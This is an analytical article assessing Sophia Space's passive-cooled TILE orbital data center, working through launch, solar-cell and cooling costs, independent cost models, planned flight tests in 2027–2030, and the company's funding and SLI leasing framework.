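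Maintenance might be a better argument for tiles, but the gain looks modest. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev adds robots and spare parts to his example, which raises the mass to 50 to 75 kilograms per kilowatt. The robots would do roughly 400 jobs a year for each megawatt. About 70 would be for parts that had failed or worn out, and the rest would be planned upgrades. A design without pumps would avoid some of the 70 but would still need new chips.

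Sophia Space plans to replace the hardware instead of repairing it. Replacing a 36-ton module every six years requires launching an average of 6 tons a year, while Turyshev's serviced data center needs about 6.6 tons per megawatt.

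## Checking the claim that it is cost competitive

Sophia Space says its system is "cost competitive" with data centers on Earth, but the New York Times story in The Star gives no figures to support this, and the company doesn't appear to have published any. Its home page offers TILEs for sale and subscriptions to computing on the company's own satellites, but lists no price for either.

Brian Monnin, a co-founder and the chief commercial officer of Sophia Space, made the company's fullest public argument about cost in *The internet was too expensive too*, published in SpaceNews in May 2026. He worked on online video at Microsoft in the 1990s, when most serious analysts thought its economics were absurd. Bandwidth prices then fell by orders of magnitude. Monnin expects mass production and larger reusable rockets to reduce the cost of orbital data centers in the same way.

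He may be right that the cost of a tile will fall, but he picked a technology that succeeded, and the comparison can't show how far the cost will fall. He is also arguing that orbital computing will become affordable, which is a weaker claim than saying it is competitive now, and is closer to Alkalai's estimate of 10 or 20 years.

DeMillo told Payload that the math worked for an earlier version of this technology, which was meant to beam solar power to Earth, but "the economics didn't quite work out."

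### Launch cost per kilowatt

Launch is the easiest part of the cost to check:

launch cost per kilowatt = (mass per square meter ÷ power per square meter) × price per kilogram

With the assumed weight of 10 kilograms per square meter and the patent module's 278 watts:

10 kg ÷ 0.278 kW ≈ 36 kg per kilowatt

36 kg × $200 per kg ≈ $7,200 per kilowatt

The $200 price is a forecast for the mid-2030s. Forethought puts today's price at about $1,500. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use $3,600 for SpaceX's Falcon 9 and about $1,800 for the larger Falcon Heavy. The table gives the launch cost per kilowatt for three possible weights.

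| Launch price per kg | 5 kg/m² | 10 kg/m² | 20 kg/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,800 | $3,600 | $7,200 |
| $200 | $3,600 | $7,200 | $14,400 |
| $1,500 | $27,000 | $54,000 | $108,000 |
| $3,600 | $65,000 | $130,000 | $259,000 |

If Sophia Space's tiles really produce 400 watts each, enough tiles to produce a kilowatt would weigh 25 kilograms and cost $5,000 to launch at $200 per kilogram. Halving either the tiles' weight or the launch price would halve that cost, but Sophia Space controls only the weight.

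The $7,200 is the cost per kilowatt that the solar cells generate. The cost per kilowatt of computing is $12,400 if 58 percent of that power reaches the processors, or $7,800 if 92 percent does.

Google's researchers give some independent support to the idea that a tile could be light, though they have not weighed a TILE. Beals writes that very large constellations may eventually need solar power, computing and cooling "tightly integrated" in one structure, and Gaalema and colleagues designed their combined panel to reduce mass.

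### Chips and solar cells

Forethought budgets $25.6 billion for the chips and other computing hardware in a 1-gigawatt data center, or $25,600 per kilowatt, whether it is in Texas or in orbit. Jetson modules might cost about the same. A kilowatt powers about 17 of them at 60 watts each, which would cost about $25,000 at an assumed $1,500 per module.

Solar cells are a bigger problem for the tile. According to Forethought, the durable, efficient cells on traditional spacecraft cost $50 to $100 per watt, or $50,000 to $100,000 per kilowatt, which is several times the launch cost at $200 per kilogram. SpaceX's Starlink satellites use ordinary silicon cells at $0.20 to $0.50 per watt.

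Silicon would save at least $50,000 per kilowatt on cells, but on a hot tile it would produce a little under 200 watts per square meter. A kilowatt would then need about 50 kilograms of tiles, which would cost $10,000 to launch at $200 per kilogram, only $2,800 more than before. Silicon also ages faster. Forethought assumes that it loses 8 percent of its output a year, leaving 66 percent after five years. Some chips would fail over the same period, so the operator might not need all of the lost power.

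Sophia Space therefore has to choose between cheap cells and the 400 watts per tile that DeMillo's 1-megawatt array implies, unless efficient cells become much cheaper. Caltech's work on cheaper gallium arsenide cells could help.

### Building, insuring and replacing tiles

Turyshev has a useful test for whether an operator can afford to build and launch a satellite. He takes the cost of a ground facility without its chips, $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, and divides it by the satellite's mass per kilowatt. For a tile at 36 kilograms per kilowatt:

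$10,000 ÷ 36 kg ≈ $280 per kg

$40,000 ÷ 36 kg ≈ $1,100 per kg

Those sums have to cover both building and launching the satellite. If launch costs $200 per kilogram, the company would have between $80 and $900 per kilogram left for solar cells, graphite, assembly and testing. For comparison, a new car sells for roughly $20 per kilogram and a laptop for several hundred. The upper end looks achievable in mass production, but the lower end would be very hard for a folding spacecraft. At today's Falcon 9 price, launch alone costs more than the highest of those sums.

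Turyshev leaves several costs out of this test and adds them separately. An optical ground station costs $5 million to $50 million, plus 5 to 15 percent of that each year to run. A $20 million station would add $20,000 per kilowatt if it served a single 1-megawatt module, but only $200 if it served all 100 modules. Clouds make several stations necessary. The operator also has to pay for insurance, regulatory compliance and disposal of old satellites, but Turyshev gives no general figure for these.

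The operator then has to launch everything again for each new generation of hardware. Launching five generations over the planned 30-year life would cost $36,000 per kilowatt at a constant launch price of $200 per kilogram. On the ground, technicians can replace the chips and keep using the same building.

Sophia Space plans to discard whole modules, including working solar cells and radiators, with each generation, but this is probably not its main cost problem. According to Turyshev's newest paper, as reported by Tomaswick (2026) in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, replacing only the computer modules would cut the launched mass by 43 percent but the cost of each completed calculation by only 10 percent, because new processors and memory are so expensive. Replacing the AI chips alone, while keeping the old memory and networking, would raise the cost by 15 percent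 compared with replacing the whole computer, because the new chips would spend too much time waiting for data.

### What passive cooling saves

Forethought estimates that a grid-connected data center on the ground costs $37.6 billion per gigawatt over five years, including electricity and a share of a building that lasts 20 years. In dollars per kilowatt:

| Part of the cost on the ground | Per kilowatt | Share |
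|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | $25,600 | 68 percent |
| Cooling | about $3,000 | 8 percent |
| Everything else, including electricity | about $9,000 | 24 percent |

The patent may solve a serious engineering problem, but cooling has never been a large part of the bill on Earth, so even free cooling would save only 8 percent. The tile's radiator also costs money, and launching the tile at $200 per kilogram costs more than twice as much as cooling on the ground.

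Most of the possible saving comes from not buying electricity or a building. With cooling and everything else included, the total is $12,000 per kilowatt. Launch at $200 per kilogram would use $7,200 of that, leaving $4,800 for the solar cells, structure, satellite bus, ground stations, insurance and spares. At $100 per kilogram, launch would cost $3,600 and leave $8,400, a much more plausible budget. At today's price of $1,500 per kilogram, launch alone would cost four and a half times the entire $12,000.

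### What the independent models find

Forethought's full model gives a similar result. With launch at $250 per kilogram, an orbital data center would cost $48.2 billion per gigawatt over five years, 28 percent more than the grid-connected one. At $100 per kilogram, it would cost $35.0 billion, 7 percent less than the grid-connected one. The $100 case also assumes somewhat lighter servers.

Forethought expects launch to cost $100 per kilogram once SpaceX can fly both stages of its Starship rocket about ten times each. If SpaceX reuses only the booster, the estimate is about $228 per kilogram, and data centers in orbit would cost more than those on the ground. When Forethought published its model in May 2026, SpaceX had reused a booster but not an upper stage.

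Google's figure of $200 per kilogram answers a narrower question. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues divide the launch cost of existing satellites by their power and lifetime, and compare the result with what US data centers pay for electricity. A Starlink v2 mini satellite comes to about $810 per kilowatt per year at that price, while electricity costs $570 to $3,000. The same sum for a tile that lasts six years is:

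$7,200 ÷ 6 years = $1,200 per kilowatt per year

So the tile passes Google's test too. But the test leaves out the cost of building the satellite, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say it isn't a full economic analysis. Press accounts overstate their finding when they call $200 the point at which orbit becomes competitive.

The projected date of about 2035 assumes that SpaceX's price per kilogram will keep falling by about 20 percent each time the total mass it has launched doubles, as it has so far. To reach $200 per kilogram on this trend, the company would have to launch another 370,000 tons, or about 180 Starships a year for ten years. With 104,000 tons, the price would be around $300. The result also depends heavily on the choice to start the trend at the introduction of Falcon Heavy.

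Boston Consulting Group (BCG) compares 20-year costs in *Space-Based Data Centers*, an article with the same title as the patent application. It estimates that a data center in orbit would cost $660 million to $750 million per megawatt today, even if engineers had already solved the technical problems, compared with $230 million to $300 million on the ground.

| Model | Launch price per kg | What it compares | Cost of orbit relative to the ground |
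|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | $200 | Launch with ground electricity | Roughly equal |
| Forethought | $100 | Full cost over 5 years | 7 percent less |
| Forethought | $250 | Full cost over 5 years | 28 percent more |
| Turyshev, reported by Tomaswick | $100 | Full cost at current electricity prices | 19 to 29 percent more |
| BCG, today | $1,500 | Full cost over 20 years | 2.5 to 3 times |
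| BCG, in 5 to 10 years | about $500 | Full cost over 20 years | 1.5 to 1.8 times |

ABI Research, a market research firm, is more pessimistic than any of these. It estimates that computing in orbit costs at least ten times as much as on the ground, according to IEEE Spectrum.

Other forecasts fall in between. Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *To Boldly Go*, expect the costs to become equal in the late 2030s. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026), which grew out of a study that the European Space Agency funded, concludes that orbital data centers are technically feasible but not yet competitive. Philip Johnston, who runs Starcloud and has an incentive to be optimistic, says in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* that orbital data centers are generally more expensive today, mostly because of launch costs.

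### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose that everything except the chips costs $12,000 per kilowatt on the ground and $24,000 in orbit. Orbit is then twice as expensive. Add $25,600 of chips to both sides, and it is only 32 percent more expensive:

($24,000 + $25,600) ÷ ($12,000 + $25,600) ≈ 1.32

A cost ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes chips. With chips included at Forethought's prices, a tenfold difference would require the rest of the orbital data center to cost about $350,000 per kilowatt. Satellites like those already in orbit could cost that much. An Iridium communications satellite in Google's comparison weighs 430 kilograms per kilowatt, so launching it on a Falcon 9 would cost about $1.5 million per kilowatt. But $350,000 per kilowatt is much too high an estimate for a mass-produced tile launched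 on a fully reusable rocket.

The models also assume very different weights:

| Source | Mass per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk's figure, used in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* | 10 kg |
| BCG, implied by its launch cost for 1 gigawatt | 20 kg |
| Tile, assumed weight | 36 kg |
| Forethought, implied by its number of launches | about 41 kg |
| Turyshev's spring paper | 34 to 59 kg |

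At $200 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt would cost $2 billion if Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt is right. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* reasonably calls that modest next to the price of a ground data center. The launch would cost almost $12 billion in Turyshev's heaviest case. Nobody has flown a large orbital data center that could show which estimate is more accurate.

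Hardware failures also raise the cost of orbital data centers. Forethought adds 38 percent to the cost of launch and all hardware except chips, because an operator can't replace a failed chip and so wastes the power and cooling that served it. BCG varies the share of satellites that fail. In its 5-to-10-year case, an orbital data center costs 1.8 times as much as one on the ground if 30 percent fail and 1.5 times as much if 10 percent do. In its most favorable case, with full Starship savings and only 5 percent failing, the ratio is 1.1. A tile array should lose less to failures if most faults disable a single tile and not the whole satellite.

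Whether orbital data centers are cost competitive also depends on the price of electricity on the ground. Turyshev finds that with launch at $100 per kilogram, orbital and ground data centers would cost the same if ground electricity were about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. Tomaswick notes that industrial customers pay about 21 cents in California and less than a third of the break-even price in places like Texas, so a company would presumably choose to build in Texas rather than in orbit.

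### Is it worth paying more to build faster?

Monnin's better argument is that capacity can be added faster in orbit. A ground data center needs a site, permits and a power connection, and he says important components can take 24 months or longer to arrive. A factory that makes tiles could keep adding capacity with approvals only for launches and satellites. A company that would otherwise wait years for electricity might well pay extra for computing in orbit.

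Forethought says that connecting to the grid can take five years in many parts of the United States, but companies can avoid the wait by generating their own power on the ground. In Forethought's model, a data center with its own solar panels and gas turbines costs $36.8 billion per gigawatt over five years, slightly less than one on the grid. Elon Musk's AI company xAI got its Memphis site running in 122 days. Speed would give orbital data centers an advantage only if gas turbines, land or local consent became much harder to get, which could happen.

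### The critics

Bill Powers, a San Diego engineer who testifies for consumers before utility regulators, told the New York Times that "the space-based mousetraps are just a distraction." Other critics in the same story say that such projects could raise consumers' power costs and add to orbital debris.

Powers gives no cost estimate. His complaint is mainly about priorities, and it is hard to apply to Sophia Space at its present size. The company has raised about $22 million, which would pay for about 0.6 megawatts of data center on the ground, so it isn't diverting much from the grid.

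The complaint is stronger against the largest companies. In *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026) argues that SpaceX used orbital data centers to support its valuation when it sold shares to the public in June, and warns that companies may offer investors an "illusion of a solution". Tokos relies heavily on doubts about cooling, which the tile calculation mostly answers. But the warning about valuations doesn't depend on cooling, because a satellite that stays cool can still lose money.

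### Processing satellite data in orbit

The company's best reply is that its first customers won't be comparing it with a data center on the ground. Satellites discard most of the data they collect, DeMillo told Payload, and even a cheap computer on the ground can't process data that never reaches it.

A rough example shows how different the economics are. A single 10-kilogram tile would cost $36,000 to launch at the Falcon 9 price. That is the $130,000 per kilowatt in the launch table, a ridiculous price for ordinary computing. Now suppose that the tile saves its owner ten minutes of ground-station time a day, at an assumed $10 a minute:

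10 minutes × $10 × 365 days = $36,500 a year

The savings would cover the launch in about a year, but they would also have to cover the tile, whose price Sophia Space hasn't announced. If the tile detects a wildfire or a missing ship hours sooner, the customer may value that far more than the ground-station time it saves.

Turyshev adds that the location can create value of its own, so the operator can tolerate a shorter life and more idle time.

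The market is much smaller, though. BCG calls processing data from space a relatively specialized opportunity. It expects orbital data centers to win 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI data center market by 2040, but the largest group of suitable jobs is work that can wait, such as translating documents or generating video in bulk. Most of the data for those jobs starts on the ground, and the tile would have to compete on price for them.

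Even in the smaller market, customers have the cheaper option of putting a Jetson inside their own satellite, as Planet already does. A TILE brings its own power and cooling, which is valuable on a satellite that has none to spare. An owner designing a new satellite could instead make the solar panels slightly larger, and would buy a TILE only if it cost less than enlarging the panels.

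## Following the tests, from software trial to data center

Most of what outsiders know about the tile comes from calculation, and Sophia Space's planned tests could replace some of it with measurements. In November 2026 the company put SOOS, its operating system, on another company's satellites. It plans to first fly the patent's cooling design in 2027, on a single TILE, then begin sales in 2028, fly four to six satellites in 2029 and 2030, and build data centers after that.

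### The software trial on Kepler's satellites

Kepler Communications, a Canadian company, runs satellites that relay data by laser. Ten of them launched in January 2026, each carrying four Jetson Orin modules, according to SatNews (2026). Sophia Space could therefore try SOOS on the same family of processors it plans to put in a TILE.

Sophia Space (2026) announced on 19 November that it had deployed SOOS in space for the first time, on several Kepler satellites. The company called this an initial demonstration and, as EconoTimes notes, didn't identify the satellites. Payload reported that SOOS ran on several processors aboard each of two satellites and moved between them over a laser link, and that Sophia Space had a customer and had extended its contract with Kepler. The company's announcement didn't confirm these details.

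They are plausible because they resemble the plan the two companies made in April. American Bazaar described that plan as an attempt to start SOOS on six GPUs across two spacecraft. But without performance results, outsiders can't tell how well the software worked.

Useful test results would include how long a job takes to move between satellites, the share of jobs that fail, and what happens when a link drops. Laser links of the kind Kepler uses typically carry about 2.5 gigabits per second, so copying a 16-gigabyte AI model from one satellite to another would take almost a minute. If both satellites already hold the model, the software only has to send the unfinished work, which could take well under a second. ServerNews reports that SOOS relies on triple redundancy, which the company could test by shutting down one copy.

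The trial also seems narrower than some early reports suggested. SpaceNews' *Sophia and Kepler to marry orbital compute with optical links* reported in April that Sophia Space would start putting "edge compute nodes" on Kepler satellites in late 2026. Kepler's ten satellites were already in orbit by then, and its next group is due in 2028, according to BetaKit's *Kepler Communications’ space-based data centres come online*. Either the "nodes" were software on Kepler's own processors, or the hardware can't launch until the 2028 satellites do.

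Kepler planned to run SOOS in an isolated container, according to Payload's *Sophia Space and Kepler Sign Agreement to Demo ODC Tech*. A container is a closed-off software environment that stops a faulty program from disrupting the rest of the computer. This is sensible for a new operating system on a working satellite, but SOOS presumably had no control over heaters or power. On a tile, managing temperature would be one of its main functions. The trial can show that SOOS starts, runs and moves work in orbit, but it can't show that a tile stays cool.

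### One TILE on an Apex satellite

DeMillo told Payload in April to expect one TILE to fly on Apex's Nova satellite bus in the second half of 2027. He said in SpaceNews' *Sophia Space claims $10 million in seed round* that the company would build demonstration tiles for environmental testing before the flight.

In orbit, the TILE will process data from the satellite's sensors so that engineers can test AI models for images and other tasks, according to Payload. DeMillo told Via Satellite that undisclosed customers will also run their own tests. These tests are mostly of computing, and Planet's satellites already use Jetsons to process images. Successfully detecting a ship, for example, would reveal little about the patented cooling.

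A single TILE shouldn't strain the satellite bus. It weighs perhaps 10 kilograms and makes its own electricity, so Nova mainly has to point it and handle communications with the ground. How the engineers attach it matters more. If the processors run on power from the bus, the flight won't test whether the tile can power itself. If the tile is bolted to the bus, some of its heat could escape into the satellite, and the bus could block part of the radiator's view of space. Neither would happen to a tile in the middle of a large sheet.

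### What would settle the thermal question

To settle the question, engineers would need mostly the same readings as in a thermal vacuum test on the ground: the temperatures of the chips, the radiator and both sides of the thermal break, and the solar cells' output. In orbit, they would also need the power reaching the processors, the temperature at the mount and the directions of the Sun and the Earth.

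The electrical readings matter as much as the temperatures, because four Jetson AGX Orins might use 60 watts or 240, depending on their settings. A radiator that stays cool at 60 watts would be weak evidence that it could handle 240.

With power and temperature together, an outsider could work out how much heat leaks through the thermal break. Suppose that the electronics use 259 watts in a dawn-dusk orbit and the radiator averages 25 °C. With an emissivity of 0.9, one square meter of radiator emits about 402 watts. The chips supply 259 of those and the Earth's infrared about 47:

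402 W − 259 W − 47 W = 96 W

The remaining 96 watts must have come from the solar cells, through the gap or its supports. That would be about five times the leak calculated for a gap with both films coated, but the chips would still be well within a safe temperature range. A radiator at 9 °C would mean the break works about as well as the coated films should.

The processors also have to run for long enough. For small changes, a tile approaches its final temperature at a rate set by its heat capacity and by how much more it radiates with each degree of warming:

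time constant = heat capacity ÷ (4 × ε × σ × A × T³)

9,000 J per °C ÷ 4.6 W per °C ≈ 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes

This calculation uses the heat capacity of the 10-kilogram tile assumed earlier. After ten minutes at full power, the tile would be only about a quarter of the way to its final temperature, and after two hours it would be 97 percent of the way. The tile could therefore be much cooler in a short demonstration than in continuous operation. If the satellite passes through the Earth's shadow on each orbit, the tile's temperature never becomes constant, and the engineers should run it at full load until its temperatures are similar from one orbit to the next.

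Aging takes longer to see, because the changing angle of the Sun can warm the radiator more within a few months than a worn coating would over years. To separate the effects of aging and Sun angle, the company needs readings from the same season in different years, or a good thermal model that corrects for the angle. A year in orbit would also take a dawn-dusk satellite through its whole shadow season.

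If the flight goes well by these measures, Sophia Space will have shown that one tile can cool four modest processors in orbit, which is the patent's central physical claim. That would be a real achievement, but the flight would not test the folding, the fiber links between tiles or the control of a large sheet.

### Selling tiles in 2028

Alkalai told GeekWire that the company plans to start selling TILE systems and related components in 2028. A launch in late 2027 would give early customers only a few months of flight data, and a full year of data wouldn't be available until late 2028. A defense agency might still buy one TILE as an experiment, but a company that depends on the results would probably wait.

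DeMillo told Payload in April that the systems would sell out if they went on sale the next morning. He has an incentive to say so, and interest from customers who haven't seen a price is weak evidence of demand. Paid orders would be better evidence, especially repeat orders from customers who had already flown a TILE. Even those would show only that tiles are useful for processing satellite data, not that a data center made of them can compete with one on the ground.

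### Four satellites, or six, or ten

The next step is a constellation of four to six satellites in 2029 and 2030, which Alkalai says will "demonstrate the end-to-end system." It would be the first chance to see tiles share work over optical fiber and satellites operate together as one data center, as the patent application's first claim describes. Engineers could turn off a tile and see whether SOOS moves its jobs elsewhere. They could also check whether tiles in the middle of an array get as cool as tiles at the edge.

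In September, two months after that interview, Sophia Space (2026) announced a financing framework for a planned constellation of ten satellites, which could include the first four to six. If each of the ten carried a cluster of 40 tiles, the middle size in the company's product plans, the constellation would have 400 tiles, or 16 percent of the 2,500 in a full-scale data center.

Sophia Space's agreement with Redwire, announced on 30 September, could matter most at this stage. Redwire's ROSA solar arrays already unroll in orbit, but a TILE is much stiffer and heavier than a solar blanket, so Redwire would have to adapt the design. The test to look for is a full cluster unfolding on the ground, with its fiber connections and processors still working afterward.

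### When the data centers are due

The company's statements about its first data center differ:

| Source | Date of the statement | First data center |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceNews, on the seed round | Early 2026 | In the 2030s |
| Via Satellite, from DeMillo | June 2026 | By 2030 |
| GeekWire, from Alkalai | July 2026 | Larger numbers of satellites and tiles in the new decade |
| Knobbe Martens, citing the New York Times | After the July patent announcement | By the early 2030s |

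Part of the difference may come from what counts as a data center. A satellite with 40 tiles would have 160 Jetsons, and the company could reasonably call that a small orbital data center in 2030. But on Alkalai's schedule, the small constellation is still demonstrating the system in 2030, so a one-megawatt satellite with 2,500 tiles in the same year would have to be nearly finished before those results came in.

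Other space hardware gives a rough idea of how long it takes to get from a first flight to regular service.

| Hardware | First flight | Service | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler's laser relay network | November 2023 | August 2026 | 2 years 9 months |
| SpaceX's Starlink | February 2018 | October 2020, public trial | 2 years 8 months |
| ROSA | June 2017 | June 2021, on the Space Station | 4 years |

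Kepler's first date comes from its sponsored article in Payload, and its second from Intelligence Community News' *Kepler expands real-time space operations infrastructure*. Kepler launched two test satellites, spent more than two years on link tests and then launched ten operational satellites. It had promised service by the middle of 2026 and announced it on 24 August, close to on time by space industry standards. Kepler had years of experience with smaller satellites before the 2023 launch.

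Adding these intervals to a first TILE flight at the end of 2027 gives dates between the second half of 2030 and the end of 2031. The early 2030s is therefore a reasonable target for a small commercial service, but it looks too early for a megawatt. Starlink grew quickly by launching hundreds of similar satellites, but Sophia Space wants the satellite itself to grow from one tile to thousands, and each larger sheet brings new problems with folding and control. A delay of a year or two to the 2027 flight would be quite ordinary, and it would push back all the later dates.

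### The money raised so far

Sophia Space has announced three funding rounds: $3.5 million of pre-seed money, a $10 million seed round and $7 million in June 2026. These add up to $20.5 million, so the company's total of a little over $22 million presumably includes smaller investments.

Alpha Funds, KDDI Green Partners Fund and Unlock Venture Partners led the seed round, according to Hogan Lovells (2026), the law firm that advised Sophia Space on it. The money is for computing systems, cooling technology and more engineers. The June round used SAFEs, agreements in which investors pay now and receive shares later, usually when the company next sells stock at a set price. Its investors included EverGreen, a network of former NVIDIA employees. Sophia Space planned to spend part of that money on a manufacturing line for TILEs.

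This is a reasonable amount for building a few tiles and preparing a demonstration, though a satellite bus, a launch and a year of operations could use up much of it. Some rivals have raised far more. *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* (Jewett, 2026) reports that Starcloud added $250 million to a single round in August, which is more than 11 times everything Sophia Space has raised.

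### The SLI framework

The $300 million from SLI would change this, but Sophia Space doesn't have it yet. The framework is non-binding, and SLI would release the money only as the company meets its milestones, so a failed TILE flight in 2027 could easily end the deal.

Libra Group, a conglomerate best known for leasing ships, created Space Leasing International (SLI) in 2023, according to SpaceNews' *SLI bets on satellite leasing with $200 million commitment to AscendArc*. SLI's chief executive, Praveen Vetrivel, compares the business to aircraft leasing, where one company owns the plane and an airline pays to use it. The Sophia Space plan involves a long-term operating lease, according to Boyle (2026) in *Sophia Space and SLI set the terms for a $300M deal*. SLI would presumably own the ten satellites, and Sophia Space would pay rent from what its customers pay for computing.

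SLI's other deals show how long it can take to get from a framework agreement to a launch. When SLI announced its plan to buy two satellites from the startup AscendArc for more than $200 million, the companies still needed about three months to finalize a definitive agreement, and the first launch was expected no earlier than late 2028. A purchase from the Finnish company ReOrbit is further along. de Selding reports in *Finland’s ReOrbit sells its first 2 GEO-orbit satellites to leasing company SLI* that the contract is worth $173.5 million for two satellites, with launches in 2029 and 2030. Both deals are for communications-class satellites in much higher orbits, so their prices are a poor guide to the cost of a satellite made of tiles.

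SatNews' *Loft Orbital and Marlan Space Award $1 Billion Contract* (2026) reports a closer comparison, a $1 billion contract for 50 AI-equipped satellites in low orbit. That averages $20 million per satellite, compared with an average of $30 million for Sophia Space's ten. One average may include items that the other doesn't, such as launches or ground stations, but Sophia Space's figure is at least in a normal range.

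The rent may be harder to manage than the purchase. If a satellite has to pay for itself in the six years before Sophia Space replaces it:

$30 million ÷ 6 years = $5 million per satellite per year

Ten satellites would need to bring in $50 million a year before interest, operating costs or any profit for SLI. With 40 tiles on each satellite, that is $125,000 per tile per year, more than three times the $36,500 of ground-station time in the earlier example. To pay that much, customers would have to value fast answers as well as lower data bills. The ReOrbit satellites have a planned life of ten years, and spreading the cost over that period would reduce the figure to $75,000 per tile per year, if the processors lasted and customers still wanted them.

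The same assumption gives about 10 kilowatts per satellite, or $2.9 million per kilowatt. That is nearly 80 times Forethought's five-year cost per kilowatt for a data center on the ground. The ten satellites therefore make financial sense only for work that has to be done in orbit.

### Paying for a megawatt

A server module with 3,860 tiles would be a much larger purchase than anything Sophia Space has financed. At the prices and weights used so far, the main parts would cost:

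| Part | Today | If prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, four Jetsons per tile at $1,500 each | $23 million | $23 million |
| Solar cells | $50 million to $100 million | under $1 million, ordinary silicon |
| Launch | $54 million at $1,500 per kg | about $10 million at $200 per kg |
| Total | $127 million to $177 million | about $34 million |

The second column includes the extra tiles that silicon cells would need to generate the same megawatt, but not extra processors. Both columns leave out the frame, the satellite bus, assembly, testing and insurance, which could easily double the cost of the first module.

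At today's prices, the $22 million raised so far would cover between an eighth and a sixth of the listed parts. SLI's $300 million would be enough for one module, perhaps two, if SLI were willing to spend it on modules, but the current framework is for ten smaller satellites. That is the better use of the money until someone has measured the temperature of a tile in orbit.
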